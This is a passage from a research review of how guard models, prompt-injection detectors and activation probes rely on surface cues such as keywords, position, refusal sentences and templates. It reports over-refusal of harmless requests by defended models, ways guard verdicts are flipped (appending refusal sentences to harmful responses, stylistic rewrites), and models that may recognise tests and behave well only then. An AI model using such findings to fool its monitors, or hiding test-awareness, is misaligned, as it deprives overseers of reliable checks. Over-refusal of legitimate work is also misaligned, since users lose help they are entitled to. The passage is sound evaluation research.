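The researchers also compared six guard models on six benchmarks. They measured recall, the share of harmful prompts that a model flags, and precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. WildGuard's recall was at least 85% on every benchmark, but its precision ranged from 39.9% on ORBench, which contains many harmless prompts that look harmful, to 98.4% on XSTest. Tasawong and colleagues attribute the difference in precision to keywords. Harm-associated words were about twice as common as safe-associated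 words in ORBench's safe prompts, while safe-associated words were more common in XSTest's.

This explanation is incomplete. Precision also depends on how many harmful prompts a benchmark contains, so it is hard to compare across benchmarks. The harmful prompts in XSTest are also questions, and they contain even more safe-associated words than the harmless ones. A guard model that relied only on these words would have missed most of the harmful prompts, but WildGuard flagged 91.5% of them. It may still have relied on other words, since "person" and "Python" are enough to tell two of the questions apart.

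Tasawong and colleagues used shuffling to try to remove the keyword effect. They assumed that a shuffled prompt keeps its keywords but loses its meaning, so that the guard model's score on it measures the keywords' influence. They then subtracted part of that score from the original:

adjusted score = *f*(prompt) − *α* × *λ* × *f*(shuffled prompt)

Here *f* is the model's raw score, *α* sets the strength of the correction, and *λ* depends on how many of the prompt's words are keywords. Suppose any score above 0 counts as harmful, and a harmless prompt full of harm-associated words scores 0.4 intact and 1.5 shuffled. With *α* = 1 and *λ* = 0.3, the adjusted score is 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05, so the prompt passes.

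At full strength, correcting for harm-associated words raised WildGuard's average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered its recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for safe-associated words had the opposite effect. The researchers conclude that the keywords had supported both correct and wrong verdicts. That is plausible, but raising the threshold would also have increased precision and reduced recall. The best setting improved F1, which combines the two measures, by only 1.2 points. If WildGuard can partly rebuild the original word order, its score on a shuffled prompt also reflects some of the prompt's meaning, so subtracting that score removes more than the effect of keywords. The corrected scores don't show how often WildGuard gave the same verdict on shuffled prompts, so its sensitivity to word order is still unknown.

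### Trigger words in prompt-attack detectors

The problem is harder for prompt-injection detectors, because harmless discussions of security use the vocabulary of attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) trained a TF-IDF classifier to detect injections and could inspect the weight it gave each word. Apart from very common words such as "and", the strongest signs of an attack included "disregard", "instructions", "system" and "hidden". But of 872 harmless prompts from outside sources, 22.7% contained terms about overriding instructions, and 39.2% contained terms about system prompts, tools or context. The classifier assigned a 0.85 probability of attack to a request for help writing an attack-resistant system prompt.

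Word counts can also reflect style. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) trained a TF-IDF classifier to recognise the outputs of successful jailbreaks and found that it mostly responded to a tutorial-like style. Refusals and other safe answers often contain structured explanations too.

A TF-IDF classifier can't show which cues a neural detector uses. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five neural detectors on 3,978 ordinary harmless prompts and on 113 harmless prompts that each contained three words typical of attacks. They then removed those words and retested the 113 prompts. The table gives the share of prompts that each detector wrongly flagged.

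| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with trigger words | The same prompts without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns are a fairer comparison than the first two because only the trigger words changed. Removing them reduced false alarms by 30 points for ProtectAI v2, about 11 for Lakera Guard and less than 1 for Deepset. Li and colleagues emphasise the difference between the first two columns, which reaches 49 points for Lakera Guard, but those columns use different sets of prompts that may also differ in topic and style. Trigger words therefore explain most of the problem for ProtectAI v2 but only a small part of it for Lakera Guard. FMOPS and Deepset flagged most harmless prompts with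 or without trigger words.

A detector that doesn't react to trigger words may also miss attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested harmless and harmful instructions, both alone and planted in a document. A harmless-sounding instruction planted in a document is still an injection, because it can divert the model from its task. On a scale from 0 to 1, ProtectAI v2 gave such injections an average score of 0.070, and the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 gave them 0.005.

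Prompt Guard 2 gave harmful instructions somewhat higher scores, averaging 0.105 alone and 0.072 when planted. It evidently responded more to harmful content than to whether an instruction was planted, though all of these averages are low. It raised few false alarms in the trigger-word test, perhaps partly because it gives low scores to most inputs.

### Position as a cue

Li and colleagues also tested chat models that developers had trained to resist injections with StruQ or SecAlign. Here the verdict is the model's own refusal, not the output of a separate filter. The researchers put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt and recorded how often the model refused each. These are the refusal rates for MMLU, a benchmark of questions from 57 subjects:

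| Model | Defence | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | none | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | none | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Vocabulary can't explain this, because the questions in both positions came from the same benchmark and the undefended models rarely refused questions in either position. Li and colleagues argue that the defended models learned to distrust later text because attacks in the training data usually come late in the prompt. The models may instead have reacted to a second, unrelated task, which is what many injections look like. But when each prompt contained five questions, refusals by the StruQ version of Mistral rose steadily from one question to the next. That fits a growing distrust of later text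 better than a rule against second tasks, which would have produced a single jump.

A further test, meant to show that the defences do badly on unfamiliar topics, adds little evidence about topic. It did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones, and its results include the accuracy lost because of question position. Averaged over three exam benchmarks, SecAlign reduced accuracy from 31.6% to 22.4% for Llama 3 and from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral, but nearly all the averages match those from the paired questions. On MMLU, SecAlign lowered Mistral's accuracy by 15 points on questions that came first and by 45 on those that came second.

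Position also affects some guard models. In *Safety Reconstructed*, the accuracy of several guards depended heavily on where the harmful passage appeared in a long prompt. LLaDA-Guard, which has a different design, stayed close to its best accuracy wherever the passage was. The conventional guards' scores also tended to jump when a short, unsafe-looking fragment appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's changed more gradually.

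### Refusals that make harmful answers look safe

A shortcut can also depend on a sentence's meaning. *When Refusal Looks Safe* traces one such shortcut from the training data to the components inside the guard models. WildGuardMix, the data used to train WildGuard, contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, and all 10,651 refusals among them are labeled "unharmful". In a second training set, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A guard trained on such data could label a response safe because it contains a refusal, even if the response also gives dangerous help.

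The researchers tested nine guards on 282 harmful responses. They added three different refusal sentences to each response, one at a time, without changing the harmful content. As a control, they did the same with three sentences that did not refuse anything. For the five guards with known training data, the table gives the share of all 282 responses for which at least one of the three sentences changed a correct "harmful" verdict to "unharmful".

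| Guard | Training data | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | based on Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard initially classified only 67.4% of the responses as harmful, so the refusal sentences reversed more than half of its correct detections. The control shows that simply adding a sentence does not explain this effect.

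The two guards based on Aegis2 data were barely affected. That dataset includes 5,200 additional safe responses that often do something other than refuse, such as explaining the danger or suggesting an alternative, so refusing is a less reliable sign of a safe response. This is consistent with the shortcut coming from the training data, but the guards also differ in other ways, and retraining WildGuard on more varied safe responses would be a stronger test. Among guards with undisclosed training data, the rate was 6.4% to 18.1% for two sizes of Llama Guard 3 and 6.0% to 8.9% for two sizes of Qwen3Guard.

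To find out what in the sentences mattered, the researchers tested parts of two of them on WildGuard. As they completed one sentence step by step, the share of changed verdicts rose from 4.6% to 10.0% to 21.4%. For the other, it rose from 7.1% to 16.0% to 37.7%. A fragment from the same sentences that expressed no refusal changed no verdicts.

Words that did nothing by themselves more than doubled the effect when they completed a refusal. If WildGuard had reacted to one telltale word, the effect should have appeared with that word and then levelled off. This suggests that WildGuard responded to how clearly the sentence expressed a refusal, so in a sense it detected the sentence's meaning but inferred the wrong thing from it.

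The evidence is not conclusive, because the verdicts depend on a threshold. In a classifier that simply adds up word weights, a fragment could lower the score too little to change any verdict by itself, but enough to change one when combined with other words. Scrambling the words of the refusal sentence would be a more direct test. If the scrambled sentence worked just as well, the vocabulary would be enough to produce the effect.

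Some guards also give a separate label for whether a response is a refusal. When a refusal sentence changed the harm label, it also changed the refusal label in only 19% to 66% of cases, depending on the guard. So guards often labeled a harmful response harmless without labeling it a refusal.

### Switching off the refusal shortcut

The same researchers looked for the parts of each guard that produced the mistake. They divided its attention heads and neurons into two groups, chosen so that one would reproduce the guard's correct verdicts and the other its mistaken ones. They then switched off the second group, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components, and left the rest unchanged.

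They did this for seven guards, leaving out the two based on Aegis2. The share of verdicts changed by refusal sentences fell from 16.4% to 3.4% on average, and WildGuard's share fell from 37.7% to 2.9%. On a second dataset, not used to choose the components, the average fell from 20.4% to 4.1%. The guards remained nearly as good at recognising genuine refusals. So a small set of components contributes to the mistake, and the guards mostly work without them.

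In at least one guard, though, part of the improvement came from a general shift towards flagging more. Llama Guard 3 1B caught 77.3% of harmful responses after the change, up from 64.2%, but its precision, calculated from its reported recall and F1, fell from about 70% to 56%. A guard that flags more of everything is harder to manipulate into a harmless verdict. WildGuard's precision fell less, from about 87% to 81%, so this shift explains less of its improvement.

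### The same words with a different purpose

Short of shuffling, the most direct test of reliance on vocabulary is to keep the alarming words and change the writer's intent. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) did this with 150 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless version that kept the sensitive vocabulary but reversed the intent. A small reasoning model with standard safety training refused 98.7% of the harmful versions and 94.7% of the harmless ones. Intent barely affected its refusals, although the comparison alone can't distinguish a reaction to the vocabulary from a general tendency to refuse. The test also measured a chat model's refusals rather than a separate filter's judgments, and the researchers' own training method reduced refusals of the harmless versions to 32.7%.

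Guard models can do much better on simple cases. The guard in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) wrongly flagged only 4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which include a student's question about how not to "bomb" a test. Its developers trained it on WildGuardMix, the same dataset used to train the guard with the worst refusal shortcut. Guards trained on this data can therefore learn both to tolerate alarming words in a prompt and to trust refusals in a response. The questions in XSTest are short, though, so a good result there is weaker evidence of how a guard handles a long prompt on a sensitive subject.

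An unfamiliar style can also change a guard's verdict. In tests by Pinneri and Louizos, ordinary paraphrases flipped under 1% of confident "safe" verdicts. Rewriting the responses as Shakespearean English, legalese, melodrama or pirate talk flipped 6.5% for Llama Guard 3 8B and 18.9% for Granite Guardian 8B. Training on ordinary paraphrases made these two guards more consistent on responses they had rated unsafe, but for the confidently safe ones the figures rose to 10.0% and 26.9%. Pirate talk is an unlikely problem in practice, but the result shows that consistency on everyday paraphrases need not extend to less familiar styles.

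### Benchmarks full of alarming words

A benchmark is likely to have a high lexical floor if nearly all its harmful prompts contain alarming words. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) audited AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most influential collections of harmful prompts. They found that many of the most frequent words and phrases made bad intentions obvious, such as "commit identity theft", "steal confidential information" and "without getting caught". They argue that real attackers rarely speak so openly.

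The word counts alone are weak evidence, since any collection of harmful requests will contain many words for harm, and Golchin and Wetter did not compare them with a sample of real attacks. Their check for duplicates has a better control: for each collection, they used an equally large sample of school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They measured how similar each prompt or problem was to the others in its set. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% duplicates compared with 3.5% in its mathematics sample.

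Even at a much stricter threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of the 520 prompts in AdvBench had a near-copy. A classifier that learns to recognise one stock phrase can therefore classify many prompts correctly. A random split would also put near-copies of the training prompts in the test set.

Golchin and Wetter also found that chat models that refused nearly all of the original requests complied with most of them once the alarming language was removed. The models evidently relied on that language to recognise many of the requests as harmful. However, a separate filter might do better or worse.

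## Do probes on a model's internal activations detect harm or wording?

Activation probes seem to have an advantage over filters that process only the text, because they can use information the language model computes about a request's meaning in order to answer it. But activations also contain information about vocabulary, phrasing and format, and a probe learns to use whichever information best separates harmful from harmless requests in its training data.

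### How a probe scores a text

Each layer of a language model produces a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, for every token. For a text of *n* tokens, the vectors from one layer are *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. A linear probe multiplies each number in a token's vector *a* by its own weight and adds up the products. This gives the token a score, *θ* · *a*, where *θ* is the list of weights.

The probe then has to turn the token scores into one score for the whole text, a step called pooling. McKenzie and colleagues compared several methods, including these three:

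- **Last token:** score = *θ* · *a*ₙ
- **Mean:** score = (*θ* · *a*₁ + … + *θ* · *a*ₙ) / *n*
- **Attention:** score = *w*₁(*θ* · *a*₁) + … + *w*ₙ(*θ* · *a*ₙ), where *w*ᵢ = exp(*q* · *a*ᵢ) / [exp(*q* · *a*₁) + … + exp(*q* · *a*ₙ)]

In the attention method, a second set of weights, *q*, determines how much each token counts. Suppose a text has three tokens that score −1, 5 and −1. The last-token score is −1 and the mean is 1. If the attention weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the attention score is 3.8.

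McKenzie and colleagues found that, on Llama 3.3 70B, probes using attention pooling, a close variant of it, or mean pooling worked best, while last-token probes consistently did badly. They suggest that judging the stakes of a conversation often requires context from all of it. Their best probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on conversations from sources not used in training.

Single words could still mislead the attention probe. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but stopped doing so when the researchers removed "emergency". It rated another request as low-stakes because it gave more attention weight to "research" and "purposes" than to "jammer", which had a higher score.

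### Averaging does not make a probe blind to word order

A probe with mean pooling can be sensitive to word order, even though an average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. This is because each activation in a language model depends on the tokens before it as well as its own token, so reordering the text can change the activations being averaged. If each activation depended only on its own token, the probe would be a bag-of-words classifier.

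The two prompts about bleach and chlorine gas contain the same words, but their average activations can differ because a word's activation can't reflect words that come after it. The activation for "gas" can reflect the negation in "Tell me how to store bleach, not how to make chlorine gas", but not in "Tell me how to make chlorine gas, not how to store bleach", where "not" comes later.

A last-token probe may rely mostly on vocabulary. The last token's activation can depend on the entire text, but the part the probe uses may indicate only which words occurred.

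Shuffling a model's activations is a different test from shuffling the words, because the model has already processed the words in order. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained a probe that processes activations in sequence, then shuffled the activations. AUROC changed by at most 0.031 on three of four test collections and fell by up to 0.118 on the smallest. The probe's performance mostly didn't depend on the order of the activations, but we can't infer much from this about sensitivity to word order.

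To measure that, a researcher would have to shuffle the words before the model processes them. The probe studies described below changed the wording in other ways and seem not to have shuffled it.

In a small test with Qwen 2.5 32B, Schwarz inserted extra characters into the prompts. A probe's AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.732 with spaces and 0.721 with underscores, although the model could still pick the harmful request out of a pair about 98% of the time. However, the probe used only the first 64 tokens, and the insertions made every prompt longer than that, so it may have missed important words at the end.

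### Harmless words in a harmful template

*False Sense of Security* is the best-known case against probes. In it, Wang and colleagues tested last-token probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on harmless instructions from the Alpaca collection and harmful prompts from one of two other collections. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same sources was above 98%. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models on sources not used in training.

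| Harmful training prompts | HarmBench, harmful prompts flagged | AdvBench, harmful prompts flagged | Dolly, harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% | 12.4–20.8% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% | 4.8–11.0% |

A badly placed threshold alone can't explain these results, because some probes also ranked prompts poorly, which changing the threshold can't fix. In six of the seven models, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful prompts than of Dolly's harmless ones.

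One possible explanation is that the probes learned to tell questions from commands. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench contain mostly commands. A probe that treated questions as harmful would do very well in training but miss most harmful commands. Tasawong and colleagues found the opposite association in WildGuard's training data, where questions tended to be safe.

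Wang and colleagues then tested whether the probe needed harmful words to flag a prompt. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones and keep the rest, as in "How to make a bread". Every altered prompt should count as harmless, but the probe classified only 24.4% of them correctly and flagged the other 75.6%.

Under this labelling, a perfect probe would score 100% on the altered prompts. The paper confusingly suggests that a probe that detected harm would do worse on them.

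They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the altered prompts, which kept the harmless meaning but changed the template. These are the results for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless data:

| Model | Source of the prompts | Accuracy, words replaced | Still flagged | Still flagged after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 24.4% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 24.5% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
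| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 20.6% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 21.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 26.4% | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 36.5% | 63.5% | 0% |

This is good evidence that most "harmful" verdicts didn't require a harmful request. However, GPT-4o was told to choose harmless words that looked or sounded like the originals, such as "book" for "bomb" and "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Some of the rewritten requests may therefore have looked like misspelt harmful ones, which a cautious filter might be right to flag.

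The paraphrase result is harder to interpret because the probe may be responding to the template, or it may be calling most unfamiliar text harmless, as these probes did with prompts from new sources. Testing it on paraphrases of the original harmful prompts would help to distinguish these explanations. If it called those harmless too, its correct answers on the harmless paraphrases would not mean that it had recognised them as harmless.

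The evidence for trigger words is weaker than the evidence for templates. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to words such as "kill". But "How do I kill a Python process?" also has the form of many harmful questions. To separate the two cues, the researchers would have needed to change the alarming word and keep the rest of the question the same. The result also varies greatly between probes. Schwarz's main probes, which used different training data and thresholds, flagged at most 1.2% of the same XSTest prompts.

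Wang and colleagues found similar failures with other simple classifiers, with activations from earlier layers, and in models without safety training. Their conclusion that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing goes too far, because they did not vary the pooling method or the range of training data much. McKenzie and colleagues pooled over all the tokens and filtered out training examples dominated by telltale words. They got much better results on new sources, although they were detecting high stakes rather than harm.

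When asked directly, three of the models classified at least 96.5% of prompts correctly in each of four collections. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models understand harm and the probes fail to use that understanding. This is plausible, but the four collections were AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly, where obvious vocabulary helps a lot in telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Asking the models about the bread prompts would have been a harder test.

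### Similar scores, different methods

Wang and colleagues also treat the high scores of n-gram classifiers as evidence that probes use similar patterns. But as with the stars and moons, classifiers can score similarly while using different patterns. Comparing probes with n-gram classifiers on prompts where wording and meaning point to different labels is more informative.

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this for a task other than detecting harm. It trained probes to predict what an AI agent would need to do to fulfil a request. Each request had three yes-or-no labels: whether it needed outside information, whether it needed calculation or other processing, and whether it would change anything in an outside system. A prediction counted as correct only if all three labels were right, so random guessing would score 12.5%.

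The researchers then had GPT-5 generate requests with misleading wording and kept 220 that passed checks by another model, Claude Sonnet 5. One request states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests a need to check live inventory, but the request already contains the answer.

| Classifier | Accuracy, main test | Accuracy, misleading wording |
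|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Bag-of-words | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

Probes on three other models scored between 58% and 62% on the misleading requests. The probes evidently used information that the text classifiers didn't, although misleading wording still reduced the Llama probe's accuracy by about 34 percentage points.

A bag-of-words classifier trained on a few hundred prompts cannot link "stab" to "kill" if "stab" never appears in those prompts. Sentence encoders and language models both learn that the two words are similar during their own training. A probe can therefore beat a bag-of-words classifier just because the language model has already learned which words are similar, but that explanation is less convincing when the probe also beats sentence embeddings by 23 points.

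Part of the Llama probe's success may come from the labelling rules. The probe did best on requests with misleading cues about whether anything would change, getting 97.3% of those labels right. That label followed the literal verb, so "find a hotel" counted as changing nothing even if the user meant to book one. On the other two kinds of misleading cue, the probe got 72.7% and 67.1% of the relevant labels right, compared with 61.0% and 44.3% for bag-of-words.

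There is similar but weaker evidence that probes detect harm rather than wording. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, whose harmless and harmful prompts share alarming words, and tested them on types of prompts left out of training. Probes on four models had AUROCs between 0.878 and 0.931, while the best text classifier, which used short runs of characters, reached 0.728. The paper did not compare the probes with sentence embeddings, so some of the gap may arise because activations capture relationships between words better than runs of characters do.

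The probes' advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, another collection of harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. At their default thresholds, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the harmful prompts, but also 29% to 42% of the harmless, harmful-sounding ones. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so testing on those alone would not have revealed the high false positive rate on harmful-sounding prompts.

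*The Illusion of Intent* reports that probes' AUROC dropped from 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed from the prompts. A probe that could no longer tell harmful prompts from harmless ones would score 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that it nearly always ranked harmful prompts below harmless ones. The altered prompts must still have differed systematically, so removing the words apparently did more than take away a useful cue.

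### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

A test can also hold the topic constant and change what the user wants done. Matching prompts on length is easier but does much less to rule out shortcuts. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.999 on 202 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with equal numbers of words. Length can't explain that result, but topic or vocabulary still could.

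Schwarz built 450 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair concerned the same topic and had a similar form, but only one asked for something harmful. For example, a request to deploy malware and a request to analyse it after an attack can share most of their technical terms. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair.

For the main probes, Schwarz separately averaged the activations of 100 harmful AdvBench prompts and 100 harmless Alpaca instructions. Schwarz then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay in the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one, and set the threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 AdvBench prompts.

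Probes on five models separated AdvBench's harmful prompts from XSTest's harmless ones with AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a conventional test. The next table shows how the probes and some alternatives did on the primary set of 70 matched pairs.

| Classifier | Training data | AUROC | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main probes | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.701–0.860 | 94–100% | 69–99% |
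| Logistic probes and two nonlinear types | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.799–0.893 (logistic) | 20–67% | 0–21% |
| TF-IDF, words or characters | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.535–0.567 | 73–79% | 66–80% |
| Probes that correct for normal variation in activations | 3,008 more varied requests | 0.943–0.974 | 87–97% | 13–26% |

The main probes would have blocked most of the legitimate work, yet they scored the harmful request above its harmless counterpart in 83% to 93% of pairs. Both results can occur together if the topic affects the score more than the requested action does. Suppose a harmful and a harmless request about malware score 9 and 7, and a similar pair about picking locks scores 6 and 4. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful lock-picking request also flags the harmless malware request.

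Even with a new threshold chosen using other matched pairs, the error rate still averaged 23% to 33% across the two classes. Schwarz therefore argues that such probes detect risky subject matter but can't be used to decide whether a particular request is acceptable, and notes a similar problem with probes for rule compliance.

The probes still did better than TF-IDF, which was close to chance with the same training data, so they weren't relying only on the words that separate AdvBench from Alpaca. The last row of the table suggests that much of the failure came from narrow training data or the simple scoring rule. The probes in that row also used a different prompt format and pooling method, so it is unclear which change helped. On the other three collections of pairs, they caught only 56% to 91% of harmful requests and flagged 5% to 14% of harmless ones.

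Probes trained on the matched pairs did best, with AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on pairs left out of training. But a word-based TF-IDF classifier trained the same way reached 0.955, so matching the topic had not removed all the wording cues. This may be because harmless requests more often contain words such as "analyse" or "authorised". An automated check found that the topics matched in 93% of cases, but the forms of the requests matched in only 72%. The high scores are therefore not clear evidence that the probes recognise harmful intent.

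### The model's own decision as a cue

A probe may also respond to whether the model is about to refuse. Such a probe would score well on most benchmarks, since models refuse most openly harmful requests, but it could not act as an independent check on the model.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 38 detectors built on activations in 15 models. Their main example was Latent Guard, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025 to catch harmful requests even when the model complies. At each layer, it compares a prompt's activation *h* with the average activation of harmful prompts, *μ*⁺, and of harmless ones, *μ*⁻:

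score = average over layers of [cos(*h*, *μ*⁺) − cos(*h*, *μ*⁻)]

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A score of 0 or more counts as harmful.

The researchers took the activation at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the model's reply. The second position comes after some fixed formatting tokens, and by then it may already be settled whether the model will refuse or answer.

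The researchers tested the detectors on 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts with misleading wording. Some harmful prompts included a respectable justification, and some harmless ones contained words such as "murder". To make the comparison fair, they set each detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. The figures are medians over the 15 models.

| Detector | Training examples per class | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
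|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | – | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 100 | 0.62 | 23% |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 2,000 | 0.65 | 24% |
| Linear probe, end of request | 2,000 | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| TF-IDF | 2,000 | 0.75 | 24% |
| Sentence embeddings, linear classifier | 2,000 | 0.79 | 33% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 100 | 0.78 | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model | its own data | 0.81 | 39.5% |

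When the original Latent Guard was applied at the end of the request, TF-IDF ranked prompts better in all 15 models. The linear probe did better than TF-IDF, but only about as well as sentence embeddings. With 2,000 training examples per class, its one clear advantage over the embeddings was a 0.11 higher AUROC on harmful requests with a persuasive justification. The probe could also distinguish alarming but harmless wording from real harm. However, with a threshold chosen for that purpose, it flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, while the models refused only 4% of those prompts.

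Latent Guard caught the most just before the reply. To find out whether it was detecting harm or the coming refusal there, Mishra and colleagues compared pairs of models, A and B, on prompts that only one of them refused. Let *π*(A) be the probability that Latent Guard in model A gives a prompt that A refused a higher score than one that A answered, and define *π*(B) in the same way. The test statistic is

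Π = *π*(A) + *π*(B) − 1

If Latent Guard scored each prompt the same way in both models, any success at predicting A's refusals would mean an equal failure at predicting B's, so Π would be 0. A positive Π means the scores follow each model's own decisions. Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. For comparison, Π was 0.45 for the model's own probability of starting its reply with a refusal.

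One prompt in the test asked for synonyms for "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Llama 3 8B answered, but Latent Guard flagged the prompt at the end of the request, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma 3 12B refused, and on that model Latent Guard flagged the prompt only at the point just before the reply.

The gain over refusal is also smaller than it appears in the table. The median improvement within a model was 7.4 percentage points, less than the 12-point gap between the two medians. The researchers identified refusals by searching replies for standard phrases, which missed refusals worded differently. Of the 135 replies to harmful prompts that they audited after the search had counted them as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Some of the apparent gain therefore came from Latent Guard detecting refusals that the search had missed.

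Linear probes at this position also got worse when trained on more examples of harm. With 100 examples per class, they caught 8.2 points more than the model's refusals did, but with 2,000 they caught 2.5 points less, and their scores followed the model's decision less closely. The extra examples should have helped if the probes' initial advantage had come from recognising harm.

Mishra and colleagues did not test mean or attention pooling, so a probe that combines evidence from several positions might do better. The probes they did test often missed the same disguised requests as the model. For example, Gemma 3 12B explained how to fabricate invoices after a user presented the request as fraud prevention. Neither the linear probe nor Latent Guard, at either position, flagged the request, and Llama Guard 3 also missed it.

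## Do detectors of deception and of test-taking respond to style and format?

A careful reader can usually tell that a request is harmful, but lies are harder to spot because whether an answer is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. Researchers train deception probes on a model's activations to try to detect when it says something it believes is false in order to mislead.

Researchers use evaluation-awareness probes to detect whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. Such a model might behave well only during tests, and it may not write down what it has noticed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than Opus 4.5 (45.5% versus 12.5%), but it was less likely to mention them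 unprompted (2.3% versus 11.0%).

Researchers can't see from the text whether a model believes what it says or recognizes that it is being tested, so they have to train probes on examples that stand in for these states. The examples being contrasted usually differ in wording and format too.

### Honest text that looks deceptive

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two probes for Llama 3.3 70B that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. The instruction-pair probe was trained on statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The role-play probe was trained on short scenes in which a character either tells the truth or lies for some benefit. Each test text has a typical feature of deception but misleads nobody, so every flag is a false positive.

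| Test | Surface feature it keeps | Why there is no intent to deceive | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | A false statement | The tone makes the falsehood obvious | 87–100% |
| "Wrong answers only" | A false statement | The user asked for one as a game | 87–100% |
| Recital | A character's lie, word for word | An actor is rehearsing a line | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | A false statement in character | The character knows no better | 4% (instruction-pair), 96% (role-play) |
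| Visiting alien | A character who may misunderstand Earth | The character knows no better | below 36% |
| Paraphrase | A character's lie in new words | A writing assistant is rewording dialogue | below 36% |
| Translation | A character's lie in Spanish | A translator is doing their job | below 36% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to role-play, false statements or text about deception rather than to intent. None of these explains all the results by itself. The instruction-pair probe flagged almost none of the peasant's statements, although one was that the human eye can see evil spirits. The paraphrases and translations were flagged far less often than the recitals, although they repeat the same kind of lie. This may be because the recital prompt calls the excuse "fabricated", or because the paraphrases add harmless remarks around the lie, which dilute a score averaged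 over all the tokens.

The alien test may be too easy. In the published example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so there is no falsehood to flag.

All the texts are honest, so the test also can't show whether real lies would score higher than sarcasm. If they did, a higher threshold would remove many of the false alarms.

### What an instruction pair holds constant

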